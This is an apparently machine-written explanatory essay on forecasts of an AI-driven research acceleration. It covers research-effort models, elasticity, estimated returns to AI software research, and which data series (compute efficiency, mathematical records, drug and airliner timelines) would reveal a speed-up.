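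For the tenfold forecasts to be right, at most a tenth of the time that research takes today can consist of steps that nobody manages to shorten or run in parallel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gets around this by assuming that no single input sets a ceiling. Its model calculates research effort as

*C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

where *C* is thinking, by people or machines, and *P* is everything else. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on staff. If thinking increases 1,000-fold and everything else stays the same, effort rises 126-fold.

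That formula has an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity were 0.5 and thinking still had a weight of 70%, effort could never rise by more than a factor of 3.3. Two forecasters who agree on how much of research is thinking can therefore reach very different answers if they disagree about how well thinking can replace laboratories, telescopes and trials. No one has measured how well it can do so for technology as a whole. Thinking's share of spending is also a doubtful guide, since a step can cost little and still take years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges possible lags of a few years but predicts that they would delay the acceleration, not prevent it.

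Forecasts about AI itself depend on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Forethought estimates that each time the total amount of research done on AI software has doubled, the software's efficiency has doubled one to four times. If AI did its own research, progress would keep accelerating if this number stayed above one, but the acceleration would die out if it were below one. Computing power was also growing in the past, and without that growth Forethought lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2, which includes both outcomes. At the fast end, AI software could double in efficiency every few days.

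Epoch AI thinks AI could plausibly improve very quickly once it does its own research, but says that people have hardly studied how hard the resulting technologies would be to build. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimating how long the work would take. This would be more useful than another general forecast, because the steps that can't be shortened differ so much between a solar panel, a drug and a spacecraft.

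### How a speed-up would show in the record

The most convincing evidence would be a long data series that measures a finished result and began well before AI. Counts of work done along the way are less useful. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every human workday by mid-August 2026. This figure measures how much effort OpenAI adds, but not how much faster its research goes.

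In mathematics, one such series already shows a large jump. DeBardeleben describes a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps of each other. By October 7, 2026, mathematicians had replaced records 192 times that year, affecting 80 of the table's 126 entries. Data on older updates are incomplete and the timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible, but a computer can check every new record exactly.

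For AI research, the best data series to track is the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Forethought cites an estimate that this requirement halved about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If it started halving every month or two while companies' computing power grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

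By some measures, research as a whole has been slowing. One Useful Thing's *Four Singularities for Research* cites a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, a decline of roughly 5% a year. A lasting reversal would be significant, although the measure will be harder to interpret when software does much of the research. GDP would be a poor guide because, as Epoch AI notes, it may provide little information about when a particular technology arrives.

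For physical products, the clearest measures of development speed are the time from an airliner's launch to its first passengers and the time from a drug's design to its approval. Both will be slow to show a change. An airliner launched in 2027 may not carry passengers until the mid-2030s, however quickly engineers design its wings. The time from choosing a drug's target to the first human trial could show a change within two or three years, but it covers only the part of drug development that computers already speed up most.
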